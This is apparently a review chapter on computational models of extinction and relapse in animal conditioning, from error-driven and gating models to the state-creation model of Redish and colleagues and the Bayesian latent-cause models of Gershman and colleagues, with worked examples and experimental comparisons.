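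If players expect a reaction from each of two foods and add these expectations when the foods are presented together, they should make a larger error when no reaction follows, so the target should lose more strength. Earlier animal experiments had found this benefit. In the game, the super-extinction group stopped predicting the reaction sooner than the control group, but then showed much more recovery against background C. Deepened extinction gave no advantage over the control procedure, even though players in that group predicted the reaction more often when the second food appeared with the target, as if they were adding the two expectations.

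A configural model can explain why extinction was faster with two foods yet less durable. Players in the super-extinction group learned that two foods together produced nothing, and the target alone is a different pattern. With d = 2, the test pattern has a similarity of 1/4 to the target alone against background B, but only 1/6 to the pair, so less of the inhibition carries over to the test. The Rescorla–Wagner model with added combination cues offers a similar explanation, in which the pair becomes a safety signal and protects the target from extinction.

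Pearce's model fit the data best overall after a penalty for complexity, and was best for 107 of the 174 players. The Rescorla–Wagner model with combination cues was best for 40, and the simple version for 27. Brudan and colleagues also tested another food against background B to see whether the background had become a safety signal. If it had, players who later showed recovery should have responded less to that food. They responded slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant.

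The recovery test was a single trial in a game, so the result is weak evidence of how long a strong fear would stay away. The control group is also a problem, because players who had always seen the target alone faced a smaller change at the test than those who had always seen it in a pair. Brudan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the effect of this difference from an effect of the second food's strength. Pearce's model also predicts a steep drop in responding when the context changes before extinction begins. The players showed such a drop, but rats that have learned to fear a tone generally do not.

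### A gate that shields an action

The models described so far protect an old association by cancelling its effect. In *Expanding the role of striatal cholinergic interneurons and the midbrain dopamine system*, Crossley, Horvitz and colleagues (2015) instead propose that the brain switches off the pathway through which the association would act, and that this also stops the association from changing. They model the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions.

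In the model, a rat presses a lever when a signal travels from the sensory cortex to the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia. Learning to press strengthens the connection between these two regions. A group of striatal neurons releases acetylcholine, which blocks the signal. In a place where presses earn food, these neurons learn to pause, and each pause lets the signal through.

Dopamine controls both kinds of learning. An unexpected pellet raises dopamine, which strengthens the connection for pressing and the connection that makes the gate neurons pause. A missing pellet lowers dopamine and weakens both. But the connection for pressing can change only when the striatal neurons that receive the signal are active. After enough missing pellets, the gate neurons stop pausing and the gate closes. The rat then stops pressing, and the connection for pressing stops weakening because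 no signal reaches the striatal neurons.

If pellets return, the gate opens and the action is still well learned, which explains rapid reacquisition. The simulated animal can discover that pellets are back only because it also presses at random on 10% of trials. Without those presses, a closed gate would stay closed, much as a stored value stays wrong when an agent never tries the action again.

Crossley and colleagues also simulate an experiment by Woods and Bouton in which gradual extinction slowed relearning. Rats first earned a pellet about every 32 seconds. During extinction, some received no pellets, while others received them less and less often, down to about one every 16 minutes. The rats that still received pellets took longer to stop pressing and then relearned more slowly when pellets became more frequent again. In the model, each occasional pellet keeps the gate partly open,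 so the unrewarded presses in between can weaken the connection that stopping reward abruptly would have preserved.

To produce renewal, the gate's input must differ between rooms. The gate has 36 inputs, of which eight respond only to room A, eight only to room B, eight only to room C and twelve to all three. Extinction in room B leaves the inputs for room A almost unchanged, so the gate opens as soon as the rat returns there. It opens less in a new room, which explains why ABC and AAB renewal are weaker. Crossley and colleagues say that spontaneous recovery follows from the same mechanism, but they did not simulate it or reinstatement.

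Recent experiments confirm that acetylcholine contributes to extinction. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that extinction increased acetylcholine release and that triggering bursts of firing in the neurons that release it sped up extinction. *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction* (Bouabid, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that acetylcholine rose in part of the mouse striatum when expected rewards were missing, and that blocking its release there impaired extinction.

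Both results fit a gate that closes when reward stops. But Bouabid and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine weakens the association between cue and reward, whereas in the gating model it protects the learned action from weakening. A relapse test could help decide between these accounts. If acetylcholine closes a protective gate, blocking it during extinction should make animals slower to stop responding but less likely to relapse later, because the open gate exposes the association to unlearning. If acetylcholine weakens the association directly, blocking it should leave more of the association intact to return later.

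### How a room can hold back an action

Bouton and colleagues (2011) provide some of the clearest evidence on renewal of rewarded actions. They trained rats to press a lever for food in chambers that differed in smell and, in most cases, in floors and wall patterns. After extinction, they tested each rat without food in both the extinction chamber and a different one.

All 16 rats in the ABA group pressed more after returning to the training chamber, and their average rate rose more than tenfold. All 16 in the AAB group also pressed more in the other chamber, by 67% on average. In a separate experiment, 15 of 16 rats showed ABC renewal. Tripling the extinction sessions from 4 to 12 did not measurably weaken AAB renewal. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* (Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux, 2021) reports the same three kinds of renewal for avoidance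 responses.

The large advantage of ABA renewal is hard to explain with contextual inhibition. In the earlier table, room A slightly raises the rat's expectation because outcomes occurred there. Bouton and colleagues tested this idea by returning some rats to the training chamber 16 times during the extinction phase, with no lever and no food. These visits should have removed any expectation of food from the chamber itself, but renewal was just as strong in these rats as in rats that made no visits.

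The chamber may instead act on the response directly. Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for reward, then extinguished one during a light and the other during a noise. Each response was weakest when he tested it with the stimulus that had accompanied its extinction. If the light had simply predicted "no food", it should have suppressed both responses equally. The rats may have learned to withhold one particular response when the light was on, or that this response earned nothing then, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

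There is some evidence against direct inhibition of the response. If animals learn to withhold an action by performing it without reward, those that respond most during extinction should relapse least. Bouton and colleagues cite studies of Pavlovian extinction in which animals that responded more also showed more renewal and spontaneous recovery. These studies concerned responses to cues, so they don't rule out direct inhibition of a rewarded action.

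*Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures* formalizes direct inhibition. Cues and contexts can each drive a response and inhibit it at the same time. Reward strengthens the drives, missing reward strengthens the inhibitions, and the animal makes the response with the strongest net drive. Extinction can therefore suppress an action without erasing the drive behind it. Because contexts have their own links to responses, what an animal learns in one session can also bias its later responses to new cues in the same place.

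### What this family still leaves unexplained

Error-driven learning can explain much more about relapse than the plain model suggests, but only with additional assumptions. The fullest model by Paskewitz and colleagues, Revised CompAct, makes five changes to the 1972 rule:

- The animal's expectation cannot fall below zero.
- Inhibition fades with time, while fear does not.
- Combinations of cues have strengths of their own.
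- The animal learns more slowly about familiar cues.
- Cues compete for attention, and the best predictors win.

Several of these additions have support from experiments unrelated to relapse, so they are not just ad hoc fixes. But Paskewitz and colleagues set the parameters by hand and aimed only to reproduce which group showed more fear. Their models still need the arbitrary duplicates to explain why fear of two cues recovers by different amounts in the same room, and they cannot explain why renewal can be specific to one cue when the original fear transfers readily between rooms. They also wrongly predict that extinction with three cues together protects better against relapse than extinction with two.

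None of the simulations described here covers all four forms of relapse. Paskewitz and colleagues simulate renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, while the gating model covers renewal and rapid reacquisition. The gating model also needs a second learning process for recognising when and where reward is available. Crossley and colleagues compare this process to the situation-recognition part of an earlier model by Redish and colleagues. In that model, a learner creates a new state when reward stops.

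## Adding new states when reward stops: the model of Redish and colleagues

Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007), in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, start from the usual criticism of temporal-difference learning, that extinguished responses return too quickly for extinction to be mere unlearning. They keep the learning rule but add a second process that sorts the agent's experience into situations. The agent can then hold one value for pressing a lever in a situation where presses earn food and another in a situation where they don't.

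### Two processes in one agent

At each step the agent observes the context, the cue, whether a reward has just arrived, and how long it has been since the last one. A classifier compares this observation with the states in the agent's memory. Each state has a prototype, which records a typical observation and how much variation around it is normal (mathematically, a bell curve in several dimensions). The other process is a Q-learner of the kind described earlier, which stores a value for each action in each state.

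One step of the model runs as follows:

1. The classifier finds the prototype that best matches the current observation, and the agent takes itself to be in that state.
2. If no prototype matches well enough, the classifier creates a new state, with action values of zero.
3. The agent chooses an action, usually one with a high value in its current state.
4. The agent calculates the prediction error δ and corrects the value of the action it has just taken.
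5. The agent updates a running average of its recent negative prediction errors.

The running average connects the two processes. One missing reward barely changes it, but several in a row change it enough to make the classifier more sensitive to the details of the current observation. In effect, the agent pays closer attention to its surroundings, where it is likely to find a clue to what has changed. Differences it used to ignore now count against a match, so it is more likely to create a new state. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* applies the same idea to the brain, where persistently large errors might signal that the world has entered a new state.

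### What happens to the old value

A simplified version of the classifier shows how a new state protects an old value. Suppose the classifier counts the features that differ from the prototype, multiplies the count by an attention weight, and creates a new state when the result is above 3. The weight starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 with each missing reward. The agent has learned to press a lever in room A, where pressing has a value of 1. It now presses a lever in room B and gets no reward.

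The room and the reward both differ from training, so the mismatch is 2 on the first trial. It rises to 2.5 on the second and 3 on the third. The agent treats all three trials as examples of the old state, and with α = 0.1 the value of pressing falls from 1 to 0.73. On the fourth trial the mismatch reaches 3.5, and the agent creates a new state.

From then on, missing rewards affect only the new state. The old value stays at 0.73 however long extinction lasts, whereas a learner with a single state would be down to 0.12 after twenty trials. When the agent returns to room A, it has only the room to compare before its first press. The room matches the old prototype, so the agent presses again.

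If extinction takes place in room A instead, only the reward differs. The mismatch then doesn't pass 3 until the tenth trial, when the old value has already fallen to 0.39. Changing the room preserves more of the old value because it makes the change in reward easier to notice.

Redish and colleagues used the full model to simulate ABA renewal. The agents learned to respond for reward in one context and stopped responding during extinction in another. When returned to the first context, they responded again, because the classifier assigned the situation to the training state, whose action value was still high. Each agent switches to a new state abruptly, but the average response rate across many agents can still fall smoothly because they switch at different times.

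The paper also applies the model to problem gambling. A gambler who treats a run of losses as a separate situation keeps the value that earlier wins gave to betting, and may bet again when something suggests that the winning situation is back.

### Why this is still temporal-difference learning

The Q-learner in this model still unlearns when a reward is missing, as any Q-learner does, but it differs in which state's value it corrects.

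The plain model can't explain renewal if the two rooms are one state, and it can't explain why fear carries over to room B if they are two. The model of Redish and colleagues can explain both, because an agent can treat the rooms as one state at first and separate them once its expectations start to fail. But this works only if the change of room is too small to create a new state by itself.

The main disagreement is therefore about how a learner forms its states. Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, replace the classifier with Bayesian inference about hidden causes, but they think the two approaches are more similar than they seem. Their learner must track the average outcome in each group of observations, and they suspect it could do this with something like temporal-difference learning.

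### New states after good surprises

Gershman and colleagues object to the model's reliance on negative errors. Their evidence comes from latent inhibition, in which an animal learns slowly about a cue it has already met without any outcome. For example, a rat that has often heard a tone with no consequence needs more pairings than usual to learn that the tone now predicts food. The effect is weaker if the rat first heard the tone in a different room.

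Sorting experience into states could easily explain this. If the rat assigned the uneventful tones to one state and the tones with food to another, the earlier experience would no longer slow its learning. But the food is better than the rat expected, so its prediction errors are positive, and in the 2007 model a run of positive errors does not make a new state more likely. The model therefore wrongly predicts that changing the room will make no difference. Redish and colleagues noticed this problem.

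The model can avoid this objection if negative errors only weakly influence the classifier, since a change of room can then produce a new state without them. Gershman and colleagues reply that negative errors would then lose their central role in the model. Still, the objection concerns only what triggers a new state, and does not count against the idea that learners create them.

Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, use a trigger that responds to surprises in either direction. Their learner keeps a running total q of the evidence that its existing states are inadequate:

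q ← max(q + log(L_perfect / L_current) − d, 0)

L_current measures how well the existing states predicted the latest reward, and L_perfect measures how well a state that expected exactly that reward would have predicted it. The constant d allows for ordinary noise. Poor predictions raise q and good ones lower it, and the learner adds a state when q passes a threshold. The learner can therefore add a state after an unexpected reward as well as after a missing one. Cochran and Cisler did not simulate latent inhibition, but their trigger for adding states removes the feature of the 2007 model that caused the problem.

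### What a new state should be worth

The other main objection is that new states start with values of zero. Suppose an agent learns to press a lever in room A, undergoes extinction in room B and then enters room C. If it creates a new state for C, pressing has a value of zero there, so the agent does nothing. The same applies in AAB renewal, where the test room is also new, but animals respond in both cases.

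Gershman and colleagues suggest setting a new state's initial value to what the learner expects of unfamiliar situations in general. If this prior expectation is above zero, the agent will respond in room C and also in the new room of an AAB test. It will usually respond less than in the training room, where the old value is higher, so the same change could explain why ABA renewal is the strongest kind. However, the size of the effect depends on a prior that the theorist has to choose.

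In *Enhancing reinforcement learning models by including direct and indirect pathways improves performance*, Blackwell and Doya (2023) initialize each new state with a copy of the values from the most similar old one. Their simulated agent had to go to a central port, wait for a tone, poke its nose into a port on the left and return to collect a reward. It trained for 200 trials in context A, then underwent extinction in context B.

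The agent created new states when it entered context B, but it copied the old values into them, so it kept poking to the left. It took about 20 trials to cut its responses by half, roughly as many as animals need. Only the copied values fell during extinction, so when the agent returned to context A, it responded again for the first few blocks of ten trials. When Blackwell and Doya started new states at zero instead, the agent didn't respond in context B at all. We can learn little from renewal in that case, because the agent never had to stop responding.

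Copying lets the agent carry a response into a new room, but it accounts less well for the other forms of renewal. If room C differs equally from A and B, the agent copies values from one of them at random, so only some agents should respond. In an AAB design, copying should produce no renewal. The classifier in these simulations doesn't use recent rewards, so extinction in the training room lowers the only value the agent has, which it then copies into the next room. Blackwell and Doya did not test either design.

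### Committing to one state

At each step, the 2007 model assigns the agent to exactly one state and keeps no record of how uncertain the choice was. Gershman and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who comes home to a flooded house. Rain is the obvious explanation, and a fire that brought fire engines is an unlikely one. If the person then hears that the day was hot and dry, the fire becomes more plausible. A learner that recorded only "rain" can't easily make that revision.

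They propose that the learner should instead spread its belief over several possible states. This would give another explanation of ABC renewal, because an agent in room C could divide its belief between the training and extinction situations and respond at an intermediate rate. However, Cochran and Cisler mention experiments suggesting that animals commit to one state at a time and alternate between states, so commitment to a single state may not be entirely wrong.

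But the 2007 model may switch between states too readily. In some of Cochran and Cisler's simulations, it changed its main state more than a dozen times in an experiment, while their own model, which assumes that a situation usually lasts from one trial to the next, changed once or twice.

### Performance on other experiments

The model's clearest success besides renewal is with intermittent rewards. Animals rewarded on only some training trials usually take longer to stop responding than animals rewarded on every trial. Plain temporal-difference learning predicts the reverse. With α = 0.1, an agent that responds whenever the value is above 0.3 stops after 12 unrewarded trials if the value starts at 1. If the agent was rewarded on half the training trials, the value starts at about 0.5 and the agent stops after 5.

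The 2007 model predicts the correct order because its observations include the time since the last reward. An agent used to a reward every time soon finds that the gap is unlike anything in training, while an agent used to gaps takes longer to notice a difference and create a new state. Meanwhile, the second agent keeps lowering the old value, so it should respond for longer in extinction but have less of the old value left to support a relapse.

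Cochran and Cisler ran the 2007 model and several rivals on eleven experimental findings. It reproduced four, including the effect of intermittent rewards and the rapid return of an extinguished response, neither of which any other existing model they tested reproduced. But it failed on overexpectation, conditioned inhibition and blocking, the three findings that the Rescorla–Wagner model explained. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light added to the tone. All three effects depend on adding together the strengths of separate cues, whereas the 2007 model stores values for whole states.

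The simulations used one fixed set of parameters for each model, so a model that failed to reproduce a finding might reproduce it with different parameters. Cochran and Cisler's own model reproduced all eleven findings, but they had developed it to cover a wide range of conditioning experiments.

The 2007 model also failed to produce spontaneous recovery, probably because of how it uses time. A long delay increases the time since the last reward, which makes the situation look even less like training. The agent should therefore either stay in the extinction state or create another state whose value starts at zero.

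*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* compared the model with results from three groups of mice. The model matched the results for mice that had standard extinction and for mice that also received rewards without the extinguished cue. It did not match the results for the third group, in which the researchers had suppressed the dopamine response to such rewards.

### Does the animal have to learn what counts as context?

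The 2007 model treats context as one of several features of an observation, but the theorist still has to choose the features. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested whether an animal's surroundings have a special role in renewal, or whether any stimulus can become a context through learning.

They trained seven pigeons in a plus-shaped arena, 3.5 metres across. Each arm had its own coloured lighting, a large geometric landmark at the end and small touchscreens near the floor. A bird pecked a dot to start a trial, and two symbols appeared a second later. Pecking one of them earned a food pellet. The birds learned a new pair of symbols in every session. A familiar pair also continued to earn food throughout, so the birds had a reason to keep working during extinction.

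The researchers trained the birds in one arm with a white background on the touchscreen, then carried out extinction in another arm with a coloured background. For the test, they restored either the training arm or the white background and left the other feature as it had been in extinction. The test began a minute after extinction ended, which left little time for spontaneous recovery.

The birds made about 14 renewed responses on average when the white background returned, compared with about 7 when they returned to the first arm. A small patch of colour on a screen was therefore a more effective context than the bird's location, the lighting and the landmark together. If the surroundings were the natural context, returning to the first arm should have had the larger effect.

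In a second experiment, the same birds saw the extinction colour only on the starting-dot screen. The background turned white before the symbols appeared, so the birds saw the colour for three or four seconds less per trial. Restoring the white starting screen then produced no renewal. Peschken and colleagues conclude that the colour must appear close in time to the symbols to become a context, just as a cue must appear close to its outcome.

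The second experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the symbols had already appeared on a white background in the same arm during extinction, so the bird saw nothing new when it made its choice at the test. An agent that classified its situation only by what it could see at that moment would not have relapsed either. The birds apparently didn't use the starting colour as a context, even though pigeons can use information from up to a minute earlier in other tasks. Practice may also have reduced relapse, because every bird did this experiment second and renewal weakened over repeated sessions.

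The difference between the effects of the arm and the background colour in the first experiment is harder to dismiss. It is also a problem for a classifier that raises its attention to all features equally after a run of missing rewards, since restoring either feature should then have had a similar effect. Peschken and colleagues suggest that prediction errors do make animals attend to the context, but that the animals favour the stimuli that are easiest to learn about. They inferred this from the birds' responses and did not measure attention itself.

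More direct evidence about attention comes from experiments with people. *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect* describes experiments in which people looked longer at task-relevant contexts, and what they learned there was more specific to those contexts. In related work, showing the context alone for three seconds before each trial produced more renewal than always showing it with the cue.

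## Inferring hidden causes by Bayes' rule

The agent in the 2007 model creates a new state when an observation differs from all its prototypes by more than a threshold. Gershman and colleagues replace the threshold with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Their learner uses it to calculate the probability that the current trial comes from a situation it already knows.

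Suppose a café closes on one day in ten, and a passer-by notices that its windows are dark. Before looking, the passer-by should give "closed" a probability of 0.1, called the prior. The windows are always dark when the café is closed, and dark on one day in five when it is open. The probability of the observation if an explanation is true is called the likelihood, which here is 1 for "closed" and 0.2 for "open". Prior times likelihood is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "closed" and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "open". Dividing each product by their sum gives the posterior, which is about 0.36 for "closed". Seeing the dark windows more than triples the probability that the café is closed, but it is still more likely to be open.

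In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given",

P(cause | observation) = P(observation | cause) × P(cause) / P(observation)

For the rat, the observation is a trial and the possible explanations are latent causes.

### One hidden cause for each trial

To use the rule, the rat needs a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how trials are produced. In this model, a single latent cause is active on each trial and produces everything the rat observes: the cue (tone or no tone), the outcome (shock or no shock) and the context (room A, B or C). Each cause has its own probabilities for these features. A "training" cause might produce the tone every time and the shock nearly every time, while an "extinction" cause might produce the tone every time but never the shock.

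Once a cause is active, it produces each feature independently of the others. The tone and the room therefore help the rat predict the shock without causing it, because they are evidence about which cause is active. Gershman and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume one cause per trial because experiments work much like this. The experimenter chooses a phase, such as training or extinction, and the phase determines what the animal encounters.

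A learner of this kind picks up relations between all the events it observes, whereas a Rescorla–Wagner learner only learns to predict the outcome. Animals also seem to learn relations between cues. In sensory preconditioning, the experimenter pairs two neutral cues, then pairs one with food. The animal responds to the other cue as well, so it must have learned that the cues went together before there was any food to predict.

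The rat does not know a cause's probabilities in advance. Gershman and colleagues give it a uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of probabilities as equally plausible before the cause has produced anything. The mathematics then reduces to counting:

P(feature value | cause) = (n + 1) / (N + J)

N is the number of trials the rat has attributed to the cause, n is the number of those trials in which the feature had the value in question, and J is the number of values the feature can take. After ten trials that all ended in shock, the cause should produce another shock with probability 11/12 and no shock with probability 1/12. A cause with no history produces each outcome with probability 1/2.

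### How many causes to expect

The rat also does not know how many causes there are. Its prior for the next trial, after t trials, is

- Nₖ/(t + α) for an old cause k that has produced Nₖ trials
- α/(t + α) for a new cause.

Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process. Each trial is a customer entering a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables, which stand for causes. The customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or takes an empty one, with a probability proportional to α. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) credits the metaphor to Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins, who were thinking of the seemingly endless seating in San Francisco's Chinese restaurants. The psychologist John Anderson independently arrived at the same rule in 1991, in a theory of how people categorize things.

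Here α is the concentration parameter, not the learning rate it denoted in earlier equations. It sets how readily the rat expects new causes. Before the rat considers the features of the trials, the formula implies about five causes in 100 trials with α = 1, and one or two with α = 0.1, the value in most of the published simulations. If α is 0, all trials share one cause, and as α approaches infinity, each trial gets its own.

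This prior favours causes that have been common and ignores whether the new trial resembles the old ones. Resemblance enters through the likelihood.

### The first missing shock

Suppose a rat has had ten trials with a tone and a shock in room A and has attributed them all to one cause. On the eleventh trial the tone sounds and no shock follows. The table shows the calculation with α = 1 and three possible rooms.

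| | Old cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| Likelihood of no shock | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood of the tone | 11/12 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood of room A | 11/13 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of room B | 1/13 | 1/3 |
| Posterior if the trial is in room A | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Posterior if the trial is in room B | 0.41 | 0.59 |

In room A, the product for the old cause is 10/11 × 1/12 × 11/12 × 11/13, or about 0.0588, and the product for a new cause is about 0.0076, so the posterior probability of a new cause is 0.0076/(0.0588 + 0.0076), or 0.11. The missing shock is six times as likely under a new cause, but the old cause has ten times the prior probability, and the familiar tone and room make it more probable still. In room B, the unfamiliar surroundings also make the old cause less probable, and the posterior probability of a new cause rises to 0.59.

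The rat can revise an old cause and form a new one at the same time, as *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* explains. The paper describes a trial on which the learner gives a new cause a probability of 0.2 and the old cause 0.8. In the example, attributing the missing shock entirely to the old cause would lower that cause's probability of shock from 11/12 to 11/13.

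The difference between the two cases grows with further omissions. After ten omissions in room B, the grouping that gives extinction its own cause is about 59 times as probable as the grouping that puts all twenty trials under one cause. The original memory is then almost unchanged and still predicts shock with a probability of about 0.92. After ten omissions in room A, the single cause is about 3,000 times as probable as two separate causes, and it predicts shock with a probability of 1/2. In room A, the rat has revised its original memory, much as a temporal-difference learner would.

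The second result arises because the 2010 model ignores the order of trials. It treats ten shocks followed by ten omissions the same as ten shocks and ten omissions in random order, and one cause that delivers a shock half the time explains both equally well. Later models add time-dependent priors, which make a recently active cause more likely to be active again.

Whether this model keeps the old memory and adds a new one, as latent-cause learners are popularly said to do, therefore depends on the prior and on how much else changes when the shocks stop. *The computational nature of memory modification* concludes that a lasting reduction in fear requires arranging events so that the animal attributes training and extinction to the same cause.

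### From causes to behaviour

When the tone sounds at a test, the rat has seen the tone and the room but does not yet know whether a shock will follow. It works out a posterior for each cause from those two features, and then averages the causes' predictions:

P(shock) = Σₖ P(cause k | tone, room) × P(shock | cause k)

Gershman and colleagues assume that response strength is proportional to this probability. The next table continues the example for a rat that had ten training trials in room A and ten extinction trials in room B, and has attributed the two sets of trials to separate causes.

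| Test room | Training cause | Extinction cause | New cause | Expected probability of shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Fear returns in room A because the room is good evidence for the training cause. It returns about half as strongly in room C, which favors neither cause. Longer extinction has surprisingly little effect. After 100 extinction trials instead of ten, the rat would still expect a shock in room C with a probability of 0.40. The extra trials make the extinction cause more common, but they also make the rat less inclined to believe that this cause would appear outside room B.

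The published simulation used 20 training trials and 50 extinction trials. It produced both ABA and ABC renewal, with no return of fear in the extinction room. Gershman and colleagues compared it with a 1979 experiment by Bouton and Bolles in which rats showed the same pattern.

Gershman and colleagues did not simulate AAB renewal, which the model handles less well. If training and extinction take place in the same room, the rat attributes all the trials to one cause and has no separate memory of danger to retrieve. After ten shocks and thirty omissions in room A, its expectation of shock would rise only from 0.26 in that room to 0.30 in a new one. This small rise comes from the chance that the new room has a new cause, which by default delivers a shock half the time. That default is odd, because it means that a rat that has never been shocked expects a shock on every other trial. Gershman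 and colleagues accept that a different prior may suit some experiments better.

The tables are easy to calculate because they include only a few groupings. An exact learner would have to consider every way of dividing its trials into causes, and the number of ways grows rapidly with the number of trials, reaching 115,975 for ten trials.

Gershman and colleagues therefore approximate the posterior with a particle filter. Each particle is one complete guess about which trials share a cause, and their simulations used 3,000 particles. On every new trial, the learner assigns the trial to a cause at random within each particle, with probabilities given by the restaurant prior. It then weights each particle by how well its guess predicts what happened. Before the next trial, it uses these weights to draw a new set of 3,000, so good guesses tend to be copied and bad ones dropped.

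On the first trial without a shock in room B, about 270 of the 3,000 particles would assign the trial to a new cause. These particles predict the trial so much better than the others that they have 59% of the total weight, and about 1,760 of the particles in the next draw would be copies of them.

A particle filter processes one trial at a time, as an animal must. With very few particles, it behaves much like a learner that commits to one explanation, so a rat using such a filter could switch abruptly from one explanation to another. But Gershman and colleagues do not insist that animals use particle filters. With 3,000 particles, the predictions are almost the same as those of any other good approximation, so behaviour in these experiments cannot show which method animals use.

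### Familiar cues in unfamiliar rooms

The same calculation explains latent inhibition, or slow learning about a familiar cue. Suppose a rat hears a tone 15 times with no consequence, and then the experimenter follows each tone with food. If the rat assigns all the trials to one cause, after five pairings it expects food with a probability of 6/22, or 0.27. If it assigns the pairings to a separate cause, the probability is 6/7, or 0.86.

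A change of room makes the separate cause more likely, so the early experience should slow learning less, as it does in animals. Gershman and colleagues reproduced this with 15 trials in each phase. Their model avoids the 2007 model's mistake because any improbable observation, including unexpected food, can favour a new cause.

Latent inhibition also gives the model an advantage over error-driven models. In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Paskewitz and colleagues explain the slow learning by assuming that animals learn less about familiar cues, but they concede that a tone is just as familiar in a new room. They suggest that attention might depend instead on how surprising the tone is where it occurs, but they had not yet simulated this idea.

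Blocking reverses the advantage because, as Paskewitz and colleagues point out, latent-cause models have difficulty explaining it. If one cause produces the whole trial, an already trained tone and an added light do not compete for credit. The 2010 model also fails to explain why responding lasts longer after intermittent rewards, unless the theorist adds reward rate as another feature of the context. A follow-up, *Exploring a latent cause theory of classical conditioning* (2012), aimed to identify the theory's failures as well as its successes across a wide range of conditioning experiments.

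### Animals that cannot infer new causes

Rats younger than about 22 days do not show renewal, and a change of room does not weaken their latent inhibition. Adult rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory of places and events, can show the same two abnormalities. Gershman and colleagues explain both cases by proposing that these animals cannot infer new causes. They set α to 0 for as long as the animal is immature or from the moment of the damage, so the model must assign every later trial to a cause the animal has already inferred.

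The most persuasive evidence comes from experiments by Yap and Richardson, who varied the age at which each phase took place. The table gives their results for ABA renewal.

| Age at training | Age at extinction | Age at test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 16 days | 16 days | No |
| 16 days | 17 days | 23 days | No |
| 16 days | 22 days | 23 days | Yes |

The rats in the last two rows learned the fear at the same age and were tested at the same age, but only those that were older during extinction showed renewal. The model predicts this because the animal has to create a second cause during extinction. If it can't do so at 17 days, it assigns the extinction trials to the same cause as the training trials, and they remain merged as it grows older. Latent inhibition follows the same pattern. Rats that first heard the cue at 18 days were sensitive to a change of room if conditioning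 took place at 24 days, but not at 19.

The explanation also fits the evidence, described earlier, that extinction erases fear in 16-day-old rats. A learner with only one cause must account for the missing shocks by revising what it learned about that cause.

The evidence from brain damage is more mixed. Ji and Maren destroyed part of the hippocampus in rats with electric current before training and found that renewal was impaired. But renewal was intact when Frohardt and colleagues destroyed the whole hippocampus with a toxin that kills neurons, and when Wilson and colleagues cut a bundle of fibres connected to it. Gershman and colleagues suggest that renewal may fail only if the damage affects both the neurons and the fibres passing through the region. That is possible, but it weakens the claim that the hippocampus itself infers the causes. The prefrontal cortex matures at around the same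 age, so the results from young rats cannot be attributed specifically to the hippocampus either.

The hippocampus could plausibly support this inference. Connections from the dentate gyrus to CA3, both parts of the hippocampus, are thought to give similar experiences distinct patterns of activity. CA3 can also restore a whole pattern when only part of it is present, as when a tone and a room bring back the memory of a shock. Storing a new pattern would then correspond to inferring a new cause, and restoring an old one to recognising a cause the animal already knows.

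An animal might also infer new causes too readily. *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* fitted a later latent-cause model to mice with a genetic change that mimics aspects of Alzheimer's disease. In the fitted model, these mice treated small differences between observations as important. They inferred about as many causes as healthy mice during extinction, but more afterwards, when a shock came without the cue and the cue later returned.

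### Deciding what a room means

The 2010 model treats the room as one more feature of a trial, on the same footing as the tone. Gershman (2016), in *Context-dependent learning and causal structure*, argues that this was a mistake, because rooms often do not gain associative strength in the way that cues do. In experiments, a room sometimes makes no difference to what an animal has learned, sometimes determines which association applies, and sometimes acts like an ordinary cue. Gershman proposes that the animal infers which of these roles the room has. Its three hypotheses give different formulas for the expected outcome after a tone:

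| Role of the room | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | w(tone) |
| Modulatory | w(tone in this room) |
| Additive | w(tone) + w(room) |

Each w is a weight the animal learns from experience, much like an associative strength. The animal starts with equal belief in the three hypotheses and updates it with Bayes' rule. Its prediction is again an average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

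After fear training in room A, the irrelevant and modulatory hypotheses explain the shocks equally well with a single weight. The additive hypothesis needs more weights, and Bayesian inference makes it less probable because a hypothesis that could have fitted many other results gives less probability to the one that occurred. Some fear therefore transfers to a new room. After extinction in room B, the irrelevant hypothesis no longer fits the data, since the same tone has had different consequences in different rooms. The modulatory hypothesis is now the most probable, so fear returns in room A. The model explains why extinction depends more on the room than the original fear does. But because the modulatory hypothesis already has substantial probability after training, the model predicts that the original fear transfers only partially to a new room, whereas rats often show little or no loss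 of fear there.

An experiment by Preston and colleagues supports the idea that animals learn whether a cue's meaning depends on the room. One group learned two cues whose meanings reversed between two rooms, and a second group learned two cues that meant the same in both. Both groups then learned two new cues in one room. When the experimenters tested these cues elsewhere, only the second group carried over what it had learned.

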